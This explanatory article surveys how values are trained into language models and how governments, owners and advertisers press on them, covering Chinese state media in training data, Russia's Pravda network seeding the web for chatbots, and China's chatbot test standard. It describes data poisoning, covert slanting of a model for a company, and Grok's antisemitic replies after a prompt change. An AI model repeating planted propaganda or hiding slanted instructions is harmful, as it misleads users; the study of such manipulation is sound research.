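# Political, commercial and public pressure on the values trained into AI models

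## How values get into a model, and who can press on them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek run on these models, and people ask them many questions that have no purely factual answer, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants, whether abortion is ever justifiable, or how to judge a government or a company. Norms that people chose, or introduced unintentionally, determine how a model handles these questions, including what it says without being asked, what it declines to answer, and which view it treats as the reasonable one.

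Value-setting means deciding which norms and priorities to train into a model or instruct it to follow, and developers make most of these decisions. Pressure means any attempt from outside that process to change its result, by law, money, threat, ownership or public outcry. The decisions matter more as more people use the models. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite a six-country survey in which the share of respondents using generative AI weekly rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, mainly to find information. The paper's own argument concerns alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend. Alignment techniques work for any purpose, so training that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre.

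### The stages of training and instruction

A model first learns, in pretraining, to predict very large amounts of text, much of it from the web. Before training, engineers remove duplicates, personal data, adult sites and low-quality pages. Some filters are crude, such as a list of blocked domains or a count of "dirty words"; others use a second model to score each page. The developer controls the filter but not what people publish, so anyone who can put enough text on the web has some influence on the model without the developer knowing. Most outsiders never see the training text, and only very well-funded organisations can make major changes to what a model learns from it, because that means training again from scratch.

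A few developers publish their training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training sets of three open model families and used two language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most were neutral, and politically engaged documents made up about 5.4% of the pretraining sets on average. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every training set, by ratios ranging from 1.66 to 6.29. On eight policy issues, the stance of the data correlated strongly with the stance of the models (r = 0.88), and the link already held for most base models, which have only been through pretraining. A correlation over eight issues cannot show that the documents caused the models' answers, but it makes it hard to believe that models have no political leaning before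 post-training.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with questions paired with the replies the developer wants, which the model learns to imitate. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The developer picks the examples and can change them at far lower cost than changing the pretraining text.

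This stage seems to matter more than its modest size suggests. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at intervals during post-training, asked each copy 550 value-laden questions, and had GPT-4o label the answers as support, neutral or oppose. When they trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and nearly peaked within the first 9% of training steps. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of everyday tasks, moved 15 points towards support instead. Neither dataset was built to teach politics, but 72% of the relevant WildChat sample was neutral and 67% of the Alpaca sample was supportive, and the models learned those leanings.

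A model can also be slanted deliberately. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) found in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* that a small number of ideologically loaded examples significantly shifted a model's ideology. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) provides some evidence from a commercial system. It traces most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour to pretraining and example answers together, rather than to later training stages, though the team warns against assuming the same of other model families.

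Next comes preference training, which moves a model towards the answers that people or other models rate higher. Developers recruit and brief the raters. A reward model learns to predict the ratings, and training then raises the score it gives. In one common version, called PPO, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

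Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to question $x$. The second term measures how far the model's answers have shifted from those it gave before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that shift. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the values it already had.

Bhatia and colleagues saw little further change in stance when they trained on two standard preference datasets, because the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in style. The exception was climate change, where one algorithm raised support by 27 points. They then built 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides. On immigration, PPO still didn't change the model's stance, while another algorithm, DPO, raised the probability of support by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the preferred answers were the supportive ones. So raters' preferences can change a model's values if the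 paired answers take opposite sides and the training algorithm allows the change.

Reward models add their own biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma by using them to score every token in the vocabulary as a possible response. The two groups reward different values, and the differences come from the pretrained models. They persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models with the source and quantity of data held constant. A developer's choice of base model therefore partly determines how responses are scored.

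A specification, which some developers call a constitution, is the developer's written statement of how its model should behave. Developers can use it directly in training. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises answers against written principles, and the resulting preferences are used in the next round of training. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason over written policies before it answers. A developer can edit a sentence of the specification in minutes, but the edit changes the model's parameters only through more training. Outsiders can read a specification if the developer publishes it, but they can't tell from it how closely the training followed it.

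The remaining controls act while the model is running. A system prompt consists of instructions that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before the conversation. An output filter is separate software that checks the model's text and can block it. Both can change within hours without altering the model itself. Users see the prompt only if someone publishes it or the model repeats it. They can sometimes see a filter at work. Ball and Hackemann recount how *Financial Times* journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping before a refusal replaced it.

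### One instruction in six places

Suppose a developer wants its model to follow an invented rule: do not criticise company X.

| Where the rule goes in | What the developer does | What a user can notice | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Removes pages critical of X | A model that seems never to have heard of X's scandals | Until the developer adds the facts in later training; a user can paste in a missing article |
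| Example answers | Adds replies that praise X or change the subject | Softer answers about X than about its rivals | Often through later training |
| Preference training | Tells raters to mark down criticism of X | The same softness | Until further training moves the model again |
| Specification | Writes the rule down | The rule itself, if the developer publishes it | Until the developer edits the text and retrains |
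| System prompt | Puts the rule before each conversation | Evasion, and the wording if it leaks | Until someone deletes the line |
| Output filter | Blocks drafts that criticise X | Sometimes an answer that disappears | While the filter runs |

The missing web pages are the hardest case to catch, because the result looks like ignorance. Training on example answers leaves more evidence. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that training on a narrow subject strongly biases a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, and that simple tools can recover the subject from them. An auditor might use such tools to learn that somebody had trained the model on company X, but would need access to the model's internals, which most leading commercial developers do not give the public.

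Removing the rule may also be harder than adding it. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing example answers with an unwanted trait from the training data often does surprisingly little to remove the trait from the model. The traits were negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Whether loyalty to a company would be as hard to remove is an open question.

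### Pressure, response and proven effect

If company X threatens to withdraw its advertising unless the model describes it more favourably, that is pressure. If the developer then edits the system prompt, the edit is a response. An effect is proven only if the edit made the model criticise X less than before.

Each step needs separate evidence. A letter or a witness can establish the threat, and dated copies of the old and new prompts can establish the response. To establish the effect, someone has to put the same questions to both versions and rule out other causes. This is the difficult part because developers update their models often and for many reasons at once. Bhatia and colleagues could do it because they had trained the models themselves and kept the intermediate copies. Outsiders usually have only the current product and any answers people saved.

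Public cases differ in how fully they document the link between outside pressure and a model's answers. Ball and Hackemann describe growing pressure from the Trump administration on technology companies to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion from their models. Showing that this pressure changed the models' answers would require separate evidence. For China, they document more of the link, citing binding rules on content, reports that companies filter training text and prepare sets of questions that models must refuse, and chatbots that refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Even there, a refusal alone does not show which stage of the process produced it.

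### "Ideological pollution"

The phrase "ideological pollution", meaning unwelcome influence on a model's values, appears to have no technical definition in AI research. The nearest established use is the heading "Authoritarian Data Pollution" in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, a blog post by the political scientist Eddie Yang (2024). Yang uses it to describe the effects of censorship and propaganda on the text available for training.

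The pollution metaphor is much older than language models, and censors can use it as easily as their critics. Nagle (2009) points out in the legal history *The Idea of Pollution* that "pollution" meant moral and religious defilement long before it commonly meant dirty air or water. American politicians of the 1990s called violent films and video games "cultural pollution". In China, conservative factions of the Communist Party campaigned against "spiritual pollution" from October 1983 to January 1984, targeting Western-inspired liberal ideas.

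A distinction that Nagle takes from the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky explains the trouble with talk of ideological pollution. In the technical sense, pollution is a measurable adulteration of an earlier state, while in the moral sense it is a harmful contagion from outside, and calling something pollution settles who is to blame. As Douglas put it, "A polluting person is always in the wrong." People who speak of ideological pollution assign blame, as in the moral sense, with the authority of measurement that belongs to the technical sense.

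Measuring how pressure changes a model's values requires a neutral earlier state for comparison, and a model has no obvious one. The open datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined already leaned one way. A developer who wanted to correct the lean would have to pick a target, such as equal numbers of left and right documents or the balance of opinion among voters in a particular country. Example answers also carry values. WildChat taught neutrality and Alpaca taught agreement, and a model that stays neutral on a question still treats it as open. Discover Magazine's *AI Systems Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators, Say Scientists* describes work by Buyl and colleagues, who found ideological differences even among models from the same region. They declined to call the models "biased", citing the philosophical argument that full neutrality is unattainable. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the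 Machine*, raises a similar doubt about the measuring tools, arguing that benchmarks help shape what a model appears to be.

A defender of the metaphor can make a more modest case. One can measure how far a model has moved from last month's version without calling that version pure, and it does seem wrong to secretly plant text to sway a model. Both points are fair. But the planting seems wrong because it is secret and because the planter has no right to decide, and these objections would hold even if the planted text were true.

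### Three questions for any influence

Three questions help in assessing an influence on a model's values. Is it disclosed, so that users or an independent auditor can learn what changed and who asked for it? Does it come from someone who has a recognised power to make the decision and a duty to answer for how they use it? Can the people affected contest it, through a court, an appeal, a correction or at least a real choice of another model?

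Ball and Hackemann have a related test for misuse. One part covers choices that serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users with no "visibility into, or recourse against" them, which corresponds to the questions about disclosure and contest. The remaining question, about authority, is needed because an open, appealable demand can still come from someone with no right to make it. The other part of their test covers influence that violates human rights. The three questions do not cover human rights, so an unjust law could pass all of them.

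The rule about company X would pass if a court had found a particular allegation against X to be false and ordered the developer to stop repeating it, and the developer had published the order. It would fail every test if X had bought its protection through a confidential advertising contract, though a user might get the same bland reply in both cases.

Political influence can pass as well. The European Union's AI Act restricts what developers' systems may do, and Ball and Hackemann cite it among laws that forbid practices capable of manipulating public opinion or discriminating against particular groups. Its text is public, an elected parliament and the member states' governments adopted it, and independent courts can hear challenges to it. But Ball and Hackemann note that such laws protect people only where states are willing and able to check compliance, including by foreign models.

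A developer's own choices about a model's values can go wrong without any government involvement. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with on subjects such as natalism, left-wing violence and non-binary genders. Grok's tone soon shifted, apparently through changes to its system prompt, according to Ball and Hackemann. One instruction, to be more "politically incorrect", also led to antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler. Musk had disclosed his aim, which gave users some transparency, but less than showing them the wording of the instructions. He had the legal power to direct his own company, but he did not have to answer to Grok's users for how he used that power, and they could challenge the change only by complaining or leaving.

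## State propaganda in training data

Elon Musk could change Grok's answers because he controls the company that makes it. A government can influence a model built abroad by shaping the text on the web in its language. It doesn't need to contact the developer, and it may not intend to influence the model at all.

State media publish large amounts of text that anyone can read for free, and censors delete or block competing text. Crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, collect what remains, and developers pretrain models on it. Censorship can matter as much as publishing, because the share of text that expresses a view affects what a model learns. If state media wrote 10 of 100 web pages about a country's leader and censors delete 60 of the other 90, the state's share rises from 10% to 25% without it publishing anything new.

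*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) describes how censorship affects the Chinese text available for training. The encyclopedia Baidu Baike is censored, and readers in China cannot access the uncensored Chinese-language Wikipedia. Developers who want Chinese text have to rely more on state media, spam sites and foreign platforms that few people in China can use.

### Finding state text in the data

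The best evidence so far is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026), which reports six linked studies that followed Chinese state text from web pages to chatbot answers. The team includes Eddie Yang, who had earlier written about "authoritarian data pollution", and the political scientist Molly Roberts. They use the term "state-coordinated media" for news that the state scripts or curates, and avoid "propaganda", a word people often use to discredit opposing media.

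They began with two collections of such news. One held 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They compared both with the 189,486,611 Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset built from web crawls. For each document they counted every sequence of five words, and they scored the overlap between two documents $a$ and $b$ as

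$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lists of counts. The score is 0 if the documents share no five-word sequence and 1 if their counts are identical. The team treated 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked pairs scoring just above that line, and judged 85.6% and 94.8% of them to involve copying, either from each other or from a common source.

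About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the dataset. Pages from Chinese Wikipedia made up 0.0402%, or about 76,000 documents, so there were roughly 41 matched documents for every Wikipedia page. (The ratio fell to 12 to one when the team matched Wikipedia by its text instead of its web address.) The overall rate understates the state's presence on political subjects. Between 3.28% and 23.98% of documents that mention political leaders or institutions matched, depending on the keyword, while the rate for documents about football or the weather stayed near the average.

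Unlike CulturaX, commercial training sets are not public, so the researchers tested commercial models for memorised phrases. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were distinctive of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it produced a near copy of the rest. Five GPT and Claude models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. This is hard to explain unless the state's phrasing appeared in their training data, probably many times.

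### Adding state text to a model

The presence of state media in a model's training data does not show that the model learned its views. To test whether models do, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13b, an open model with very little Chinese in its original training data, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, a second on unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by subject and date, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave all versions the same English-language instruction training.

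The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. A score of 50% would mean no difference. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Training on the other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

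The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show how large the change could be. The original model answered that China is autocratic and that the central government holds the power. The version trained on ordinary web pages also answered that China is autocratic. The version trained on unscripted state news answered that China was not an autocracy but a hybrid system, and the version trained on scripted news answered that it was a democratic country.

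This is the only part of the study in which the researchers controlled the training. Its most useful feature is the comparison with unscripted news. Both versions of the model were trained on state-controlled media coverage of similar events, so the extra favourability must come from something particular to the scripts. It is less certain that the effect would be as large in a commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on the scripts at the end of pretraining, when new examples tend to have more influence, and its training data included little other Chinese text to offset them. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be scattered among billions of other pages.

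### The same question in two languages

If commercial models learned from Chinese state media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. To test this, Waight and colleagues asked GPT and Claude models the same questions, including the set from their Llama experiment, in both languages. They translated every answer into the other language before comparison so that the judges could not tell which were originally in Chinese.

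Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to 70 questions about China and chose the Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions on other subjects, they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to chance. When a language model judged the answers, the Chinese one won 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, and 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The gap also appeared with 822 questions from real ChatGPT users and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. Someone who asks a chatbot in Chinese whether China is an autocracy should therefore expect a more favourable answer than someone who asks in English, although these rates are averages over many questions and may not hold for that one.

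A win rate measures how often one answer is more favourable than another, but not by how much. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) judged each answer on its own and found almost no propaganda in English, with one case in 1,200 answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and two in 1,200 from OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Both models produced more in Chinese, where DeepSeek-R1 produced about 1.5 times as much as o3-mini-high. Yet Waight and colleagues rated DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their prompts, in both languages. Both findings can be true, because an answer can be more favourable to China than another without being propaganda.

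### Why some languages are more exposed

A model answering in Chinese draws most heavily on its Chinese training data. This is partly because Chinese and English share few tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so what a model learns from Chinese articles carries over only partly to English. In the Llama experiment, the effects of training on scripted news in simplified Chinese spread most to traditional Chinese, then to Japanese, and less to Korean. Traditional Chinese also shares the most tokens with simplified Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean.

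When a language is spoken mainly in one country and has little text online, a government's articles make up a much larger share of that text than the same number would in English. A government that controls the press there controls much of what a model can learn about it. Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest when an institution also repeats its key ideas in the same words, because models easily pick up repeated phrasing. They found signs of a similar effect in a small study of official vaccine schedules, which suggests that health authorities can influence models in the same way.

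To see whether the pattern holds beyond China, the researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They asked four models 4,941 questions, about 134 per country, in both that language and English. In countries with low press freedom, answers in the national language tended to favour the government more than the English answers did. There was little difference in countries with high press freedom, and sometimes the national-language answers were harsher on the government.

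This helps answer the objection that people write more warmly about their own country. If that explained the results, models should also describe Denmark more favorably in Danish and Finland more favorably in Finnish. But the finding is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Developers may also train their models less carefully in some languages. Buyl and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, suggest that the amount of Russian in YandexGPT's training data may shape its ideology, but add that such effects are hard to separate from those of a developer's moderation policies.

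In a plain-language account for Good Authority, the *Nature* team concede that none of their studies proves the claim alone. Together, the studies make a good case, because the text is in the data, models have memorised it, adding more of it shifts answers, and the language gap appears where the explanation predicts. The original audits used models from 2024 or earlier, but the researchers report that the memorisation, two-language and 37-country results held for the newest models at the time of publication. Nobody has measured how GPT or Claude would answer without state media in their training data.

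### The Pravda network

Waight and colleagues think the influence they found was mostly unintentional, a side effect of propaganda that governments wrote for people. That may change, because Beijing has launched a plan to produce and export high-quality training data, as Wang (2026) reports in *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos*. The best-known allegation of a deliberate attempt to influence models concerns Russia.

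"Pravda", also known as Portal Kombat, is a network of automated news sites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. Few people seem to read the sites. A journalist at the German broadcaster NDR studied hundreds of thousands of articles from the German edition and concluded that their main audience was chatbots, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. Some researchers call this "LLM grooming", which means filling the web with claims in the hope that language models will repeat them.

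In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They also counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 and quoted a pro-Kremlin propagandist who had told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". Newport and Jankowicz (2025) gave a similar warning that month in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

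The warnings don't distinguish between two ways an article can influence a chatbot's answer. The model may learn a claim from the article in pretraining and repeat it months later from memory, or the chatbot may find the article through a web search when the user asks a question, and summarise it. A chatbot that links to a Pravda page very probably found it through a search, and the link doesn't show what the model learned in training. A model also can't have learned a claim in pretraining if the claim first appeared after the training data was collected.

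In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much less cause for concern. They gave four chatbots 13 English prompts, running each prompt four times from each of two cities, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), and just four of those used the link to support the claim.

All 34 links came from narrow prompts about details that mainstream media had not covered. Ten of the 13 prompts were of this type, giving a rate of 34 in 320, compared with none in 96 for the widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little except unreliable pages. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing its full method, and mixing repeated claims with claims that chatbots had flagged as false. The last criticism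 looks doubtful, because The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* gives NewsGuard's results as 33.5% repeated, 48.2% debunked and 18.2% inconclusive, which suggests that NewsGuard counted them separately. Outsiders can't check this without the prompts and coding rules.

Later tests have kept producing different rates:

- NDR's journalists found the network among the cited sources in 2 of 30 queries.
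- The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 stories from a different source, a Russian foundation under EU sanctions. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums* reports that 16.6% of answers used the material in ways that could spread it, while 52% rejected the false claims.
- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose subjects with little mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 relevant answers each.

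The rate evidently depends heavily on which questions the tester chooses. Ordinary users may rarely encounter these claims even when the rate is high on obscure subjects, and a chatbot with a low rate on famous hoaxes may still repeat other false claims. None of these rates shows that Pravda has changed what a model learned in pretraining.

A data void, a topic that few sources cover, can explain why a chatbot picks up an article, but someone may still have planted the article there. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids, and it can create new ones by inventing stories that no one else has covered. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge in passing that voids may be artificial, but they go too far in treating data voids and manipulation as competing explanations.

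### Filtering, labelling and who decides

For live search, developers can exclude a site from results, rank it lower or tell the user who runs it, all without retraining the model. GDI proposes a regularly updated exclusion list. Alyukov and colleagues prefer warnings on searches that return little reliable material. Labels matter because, in their results, about a third of the answers that linked to Pravda without endorsing its claims presented its sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

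Pretraining data is harder to filter, but one developer has tried. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose makers removed Russian state propaganda, partly by blocking domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. They also filtered Russian-language text by topic. Blocking domains works when the propaganda stays on known sites, as much of Pravda's does. It would work badly for the Chinese text in CulturaX, because only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. Blocking all those domains would remove about 373,000 of the 3.1 million matches and leave 2.7 million on other websites. It would also remove many pages that don't match, since Chinese government and court sites alone supply about 3.1 million documents, or 1.65% of the dataset.

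Brandon Stewart, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, says in Rediff's *AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media* (2026) that newspapers, apps and ordinary web pages repeat the same phrasing until it looks like part of the general background. A developer could filter by matching text instead of domains, but most matching documents share only some passages with state news, and some may quote the state to criticise it. Deleting them all would remove up to 24% of the Chinese documents on some political subjects. Down-weighting, which means training on such text less often, would lose less information. Developers could test it by running the Llama experiment in reverse, training two small models that differ only in how much state text they are trained on and asking both the same questions.

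Either method needs a definition of state media. Defining it by funding would include public broadcasters whose editors are independent, while a definition based on ownership would miss the commercial newspapers in China that print government scripts. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference* (Schlessinger et al., 2025) uses a middle category for outlets that the state doesn't directly control but that advance its agenda. Even independent outlets can pass on state material. The paper estimates that state media caused about a quarter of the cases in which Radio Echo Moscow repeated a quotation that state media had already used.

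Labelling claims instead of outlets avoids some of this. *SWARM* (2026) records whether a web page supports one of 20 recurring Russian propaganda narratives, regardless of who published it. Only 15% of its pages come from sites blocklisted for Russian propaganda, although the dataset also includes pages that don't support the narratives. But someone has to decide which claims count as propaganda, and that judgement is more sensitive than identifying who owns a newspaper.

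Developers and researchers rarely want to decide for themselves which outlets count as state propaganda. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of 118 million state media articles, takes its labels from a project called State Media Monitor and adds no assessments of its own. TildeOpen's developers relied partly on EU sanctions. The sanctions list is public, recognised authorities adopted it, and outlets can challenge it in court. However, its purpose is foreign policy, and it does not cover governments the EU has not sanctioned. A developer that uses it to filter out Russian outlets but keeps other governments' scripted news has taken a political position, even if it only meant to clean its data. A fairer rule would apply one published test of editorial control to every country, including the developer's own, and let outlets appeal.

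Developers could also add text instead of removing it. Alyukov and colleagues want more support for journalism and research on neglected subjects, which would help both search and pretraining. But independent reporting can be harder to obtain than state media. State outlets often publish without a paywall, while Waight and colleagues point out that independent outlets such as the *New York Times* are suing to stop AI companies from using their work without payment. Developers that want more independent reporting in their training data may have to pay for it.

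## Laws on what a model may say, and their reach abroad

State media can influence a foreign model only if its developer happens to collect their text. A government with legal power over the developer can act more directly by holding the company responsible for what its model writes. China has the most detailed rules of this kind, which even limit the share of bad answers a model may give.

### China's test for chatbots

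China's main regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect in August 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. They must also prevent content that incites people to subvert state power or damages the country's image. Companies whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, they do this before releasing a chatbot to the Chinese public.

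The phrase "core socialist values" is too broad to train a model on, so technical documents define it in more detail. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a legal guide to an earlier draft of one such document, says such documents support the measures with more specific and practical requirements. The current version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), has been in force since 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

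The standard lists 31 risks. Eight count as violations of core socialist values, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, "harming the national image" and undermining social stability. The others include discrimination by sex or age and breaches of copyright and privacy. The developer writes banks of questions that cover these risks, updates them at least once a month, and tests the model on a random sample.

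| Check | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Model refuses what it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Model answers what it should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The standard also covers pretraining. Before collecting text from a website or other source, the developer checks a sample and must exclude the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The developer then filters everything it collects. In a manual check of at least 4,000 items, at least 96% must be acceptable.

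A developer can pass by training the model on the test itself, as the standard suggests. Suppose one question is whether China needs a second ruling party. The developer records the model's answer, and a reviewer fails it for encouraging opposition to the socialist system. Staff write an acceptable answer, fine-tune the model on it and many similar examples, and ask again. They repeat this until at least 90% of the answers pass. A model trained on the questions may do better in the test than with real users, although the monthly updates reduce this problem.

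The test applies to the model's output before any other software has processed it, so a developer can't pass by putting a filter behind a model that gives forbidden answers. The model must also answer questions about China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". It would therefore fail if it avoided Chinese politics altogether or often criticised the system. The easiest way to pass is to give approving or bland answers.

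The standard's stated purpose is to set a safety baseline for a technology with new risks, and much of it would be uncontroversial elsewhere. It requires protections for minors, consent for the use of personal data, and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training that they can reach in at most four clicks. The objection is to the political entries. One covers content that harms the national image, which an accurate account of a massacre can do, and another covers any other content that Chinese law prohibits. Anyone can read the standard, and users can complain to the provider, but they can't challenge the political rules before a court that is independent of the Party.

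The standard is also recommended rather than mandatory, although regulators use it to support registration. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

### What remains when the filter is gone

To separate the effects of training from those of a Chinese company's filters, someone has to run the model on a computer the company doesn't control.

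The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) did this as part of a larger test. The Board, a group of 20 experts that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, ran two DeepSeek models on Google's cloud with the cloud's content filters switched off, and compared them with eight American models. When it asked for protest flyers and satirical poems about five governments that punish criticism, including China's, DeepSeek-R1 refused 30% of requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused 35%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick also refused 30%, so refusals alone did not distinguish the Chinese models from the American ones.

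The Board tested the models' opinions by asking whether Chinese leaders and institutions had done a good job, whether users should support them, and whether there were good reasons to protest against them. DeepSeek-V3's answers favoured the Chinese side in all 60 cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 84% of 56 cases. The rate was 2% for xAI's Grok 4 Fast and 3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-R1 gave favourable answers about Turkey only 2% of the time, so it did not favour governments in general.

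A test that penalises both silence and criticism would be expected to produce this pattern, but that doesn't prove the test caused it. The Board tested a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, from before the current standard took effect but after a February 2024 document that the standard builds on. State media in the training data could also have pushed the answers the same way. But DeepSeek's own filters could not have produced them, and a foreign company that builds a product on DeepSeek's openly available models gets the same trained opinions.

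### India, Turkey and the European Union

Other governments have mostly reacted to particular answers. In February 2024, shortly before a general election in India, a user asked Google's Gemini whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist, and got the answer that some experts had characterised some of his policies as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for information technology, publicly called this a direct violation of India's rules for internet companies and of its criminal code. Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini was not always reliable on political topics.

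On 1 March the ministry told platforms to get explicit government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Two weeks later, after an outcry from technology companies and investors, it dropped that demand and asked for warning labels instead. The ministry said it was concerned about bias and the integrity of the election. Those concerns are legitimate, but the answer that started the dispute reported a criticism that people do make, and a government that licenses models gains power over every answer they give about it. Google's statement shows that it responded to the pressure, but not what it changed in the model.

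In July 2025, in the same week that it praised Hitler, Grok produced vulgar insults about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, in reply to questions in Turkish. A court in Ankara ordered some of Grok's posts blocked, and prosecutors opened an investigation. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison. The authorities cited public order, and few people would defend the posts. But the law behind the order is hard to defend too, because the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021, in the case of a man convicted over two Facebook posts, that giving a head of state this special protection violates freedom of expression.

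The European Union regulates an AI company's procedures but lets the company decide what its model says. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The law's strictest rules apply to this tier, which covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI must now assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). It has four months to comply, and Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives the deadline as January 2027.

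The legal question was whether a service that composes its own answers instead of listing links counts as a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued in February that the Commission should classify such a service as a search engine because of what it does for its users.

Systemic risks under the Act include harm to elections and to public debate. A test by the Dutch data protection authority shows what such harm might look like. Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the authority gave four chatbots the political views of invented voters and asked which party to choose. In 56% of cases the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. Some smaller parties almost never came first, even when the voter's views matched their programme. The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice and asked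 the companies to prevent this use.

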